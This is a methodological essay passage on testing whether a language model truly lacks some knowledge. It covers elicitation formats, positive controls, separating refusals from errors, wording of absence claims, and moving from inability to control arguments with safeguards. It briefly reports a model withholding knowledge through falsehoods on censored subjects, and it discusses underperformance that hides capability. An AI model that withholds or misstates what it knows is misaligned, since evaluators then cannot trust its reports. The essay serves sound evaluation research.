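1. **Name the facts and the use that matters.** Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend starting from who would ask the question and why, and warn against questions that resemble an exam more than real use. The evaluator should also fix the pass mark before testing. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, offer a protocol for registering such plans in advance.

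2. **Choose formats to match that use.** If people can reach the model only through a chat service, the evaluator should test chat questions with reasoning switched on and with any tools the service provides. If people can download the weights, raw completion and further training matter too. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise considers the skills and computing power that different malicious users would have. Adding a multiple-choice test even when nobody would use the model that way is an inference. It is worth doing because recognition is often easier than recall.

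3. **Run positive controls on matched facts.** This is an inference from Bayes' rule. The control facts should resemble the target facts in rarity, technical vocabulary and type of answer. If the targets are hazardous, the controls can come from a harmless neighbouring subject. They will then miss any training that suppresses only the hazardous subject, so the evaluator also needs a version of the model without that training.

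4. **Separate refusals and invalid answers from errors.** AISI's graders had a separate label for replies that decline to answer, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often report accuracy both for all questions and for those the model attempted. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 60. It scores 10% on all questions and 25% on those it attempted, and the refusals are no evidence that it lacks the other 60 answers. Counting refusals isn't enough to detect withholding, however. Qwen3 32B refused only 6% of the questions on censored subjects, but 37% of its replies contained falsehoods.

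5. **Report every format.** AISI's researchers report positive and negative results alike. For unlearned models, the leakage matrix that Feng and colleagues propose does this for each format. An evaluator who tries six formats and publishes only the one with the lowest score has made the model look more ignorant than the evidence supports.

6. **Apply the same elicitation to a model that never saw the facts.** O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models that make this possible for some biology questions. If a prompt or a round of training raises both models' scores equally, the gain is probably information injection or better test-taking. Where no such model exists, invented facts or events from after the model's training can serve as a rough substitute. The substitute is an inference.

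7. **State the effort spent.** A useful report gives the number of prompts and samples, the amount of further training, and whether the last attempts were still raising the score. The 10,000-step runs by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. In the ten earlier studies they compare, the longest runs ranged from 8 steps to 3,000. "Further training did not recover the knowledge" could describe any of these, so the phrase means little without the number.

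Evaluators should develop their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that an evaluator could reach 100% by putting the answers in the prompt, and separate questions guard against milder versions of the same mistake. They also found that the best prompts and settings differ between models, so an evaluator who reuses a prompt tuned for one model may underestimate another.

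### What each kind of failure allows an evaluator to say

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited research papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. A headline that AI fails at medical diagnosis might therefore be based on a test of one small model without reasoning, tools or web search. The audit shows that readers often can't tell what the results apply to, not that the results are wrong.

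The table suggests narrower wording for claims that a model lacks some knowledge. This wording is an inference from the experiments on each format, not an established standard. Each claim assumes that the model passed a positive control in the same format.

| Result | Permitted claim | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Refused every chat question | "Declined to answer in chat" | The model knows the answer |
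| Wrong in every chat sample | "Did not answer in chat in this many attempts" | Withholding, or a failure of recall |
| Failed raw completion | "Did not complete the fact in these texts" | The texts made another continuation more likely |
| Wrong in open questions with reasoning | "Did not recall the fact with this much reasoning" | The model would recognise the answer |
| At chance in multiple choice | "Did not recognise more than this share of the answers" | A few known facts among many guesses |
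| At chance under text scoring | "Did not find the right answers more likely than the wrong ones" | An unusual wording or length lowered the right answer's score |
| Probe at chance | "This probe did not find the answer in these activations" | Another probe, layer or token would reveal it |
| No recovery after further training | "Not recovered by this training budget" | More or different training would recover it |
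| Same results as a model that never saw the facts | "These tests did not distinguish it from a model that never saw the facts" | A difference too small for these tests to detect |

The abstract by O'Brien and colleagues contains a claim that this wording would narrow. It states that "filtered models lack internalized dangerous knowledge". The body of the paper is more careful. It calls the tested material proxy knowledge and warns that other ways of tampering with the models might bring out more. For the model with the strong filter, the results support a claim like this:

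A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on strongly filtered data scored 34.7% on 868 four-option questions about proxy knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know, it recognised about 9% to 17% of the answers. It got 24.4% on 1,076 questions under text scoring. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise its scores, but the model could answer questions about biology abstracts placed in its prompt. The tests did not require written answers or measure laboratory skill.

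The longer version is less quotable, but it lets a reader see that the two formats disagree.

### Some untried format always remains

Gwern's maxim implies that failed prompts can never prove that knowledge is absent, because the next prompt might succeed. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this. They define a model as having an ability if it shows that ability for some reasonable prompt, which makes it difficult to prove that a model lacks one.

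The objection rules out certainty, but it doesn't make every absence claim equally weak, because the word "reasonable" excludes many untried prompts. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, a model is asked to translate French words. Telling it to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary supplies the ability being tested. Similarly, many of the prompts that might make a model state a fact would do so by containing that fact.

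An evaluator can also estimate how much another format would add by counting how many control facts each new format recovers that the earlier ones missed. If, out of 100 control facts, the first format recovers 70, the second adds 15, the third 4 and the fourth 1, a fifth format of a similar kind will probably add little. This estimate is an inference, and it doesn't cover new kinds of elicitation. Formats chosen before models could reason at length would have missed many of the facts that reasoning now recovers, so evaluators should date any claim that knowledge is absent.

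Evidence from outside the tests can also help. If a developer can show that the training data contained nothing about a fact, the claim that the model doesn't know it no longer depends only on the formats tested. This evidence can't replace testing, because filters miss documents and models can infer some facts from others.

In their safety case template, Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators should ideally keep trying to improve the model's performance until no known method would predictably improve it much. Evaluators should also document the process and have independent reviewers examine it. The template still assumes, without evidence, that the evaluators have identified every important reason a model might underperform. To allow for methods evaluators don't know about, Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for danger conservatively, so that a modest later improvement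 wouldn't make the model dangerous.

Evaluators can also keep trying to elicit knowledge for too long. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that they may overestimate a model if they dismiss real failures as artefacts of the test. An evaluator who assumes that the right prompt always exists can never count a failure as real. At the other extreme, under a rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), evidence is insufficient if the researchers didn't vary the elicitation at all.

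### When to rely on safeguards instead

Goemans and colleagues distinguish an inability argument from a *control* argument, that a system can't cause the harm given the safeguards in place. A developer should move from the first to the second when the evidence for absence is too weak for the harm at stake. This is an inference, and it applies in at least four situations:

- The model passes a test in any format that a realistic user could reproduce.
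- The tests miss many of the control facts.
- The model lacks the facts but can use them once a search tool supplies them.
- The remaining chance of knowledge is small for each fact but large for the subject as a whole.

The last case is easy to miss because a 2% chance of knowing each fact seems small. Across 1,000 facts, the model knows about 20 on average, even if the facts are not independent. Whether those 20 matter depends on which ones they are, and a test of facts alone can't determine that.

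A developer that runs the model on its own computers can filter requests, restrict access, monitor use and correct mistakes after release. It loses most of these options if it publishes the weights, so Goemans and colleagues argue that the safety case for an open-weight model may need more foresight. If the evidence that the model lacks the knowledge is weak and the possible harm is severe, the developer may have to keep the weights private.

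A refusal is a failed measurement if the evaluator wants to claim that knowledge is absent, because it doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge. If the evaluator instead makes a control argument, which relies on safeguards, refusals are part of the protection, and the evaluator has to test how often they hold when someone tries to get around them.
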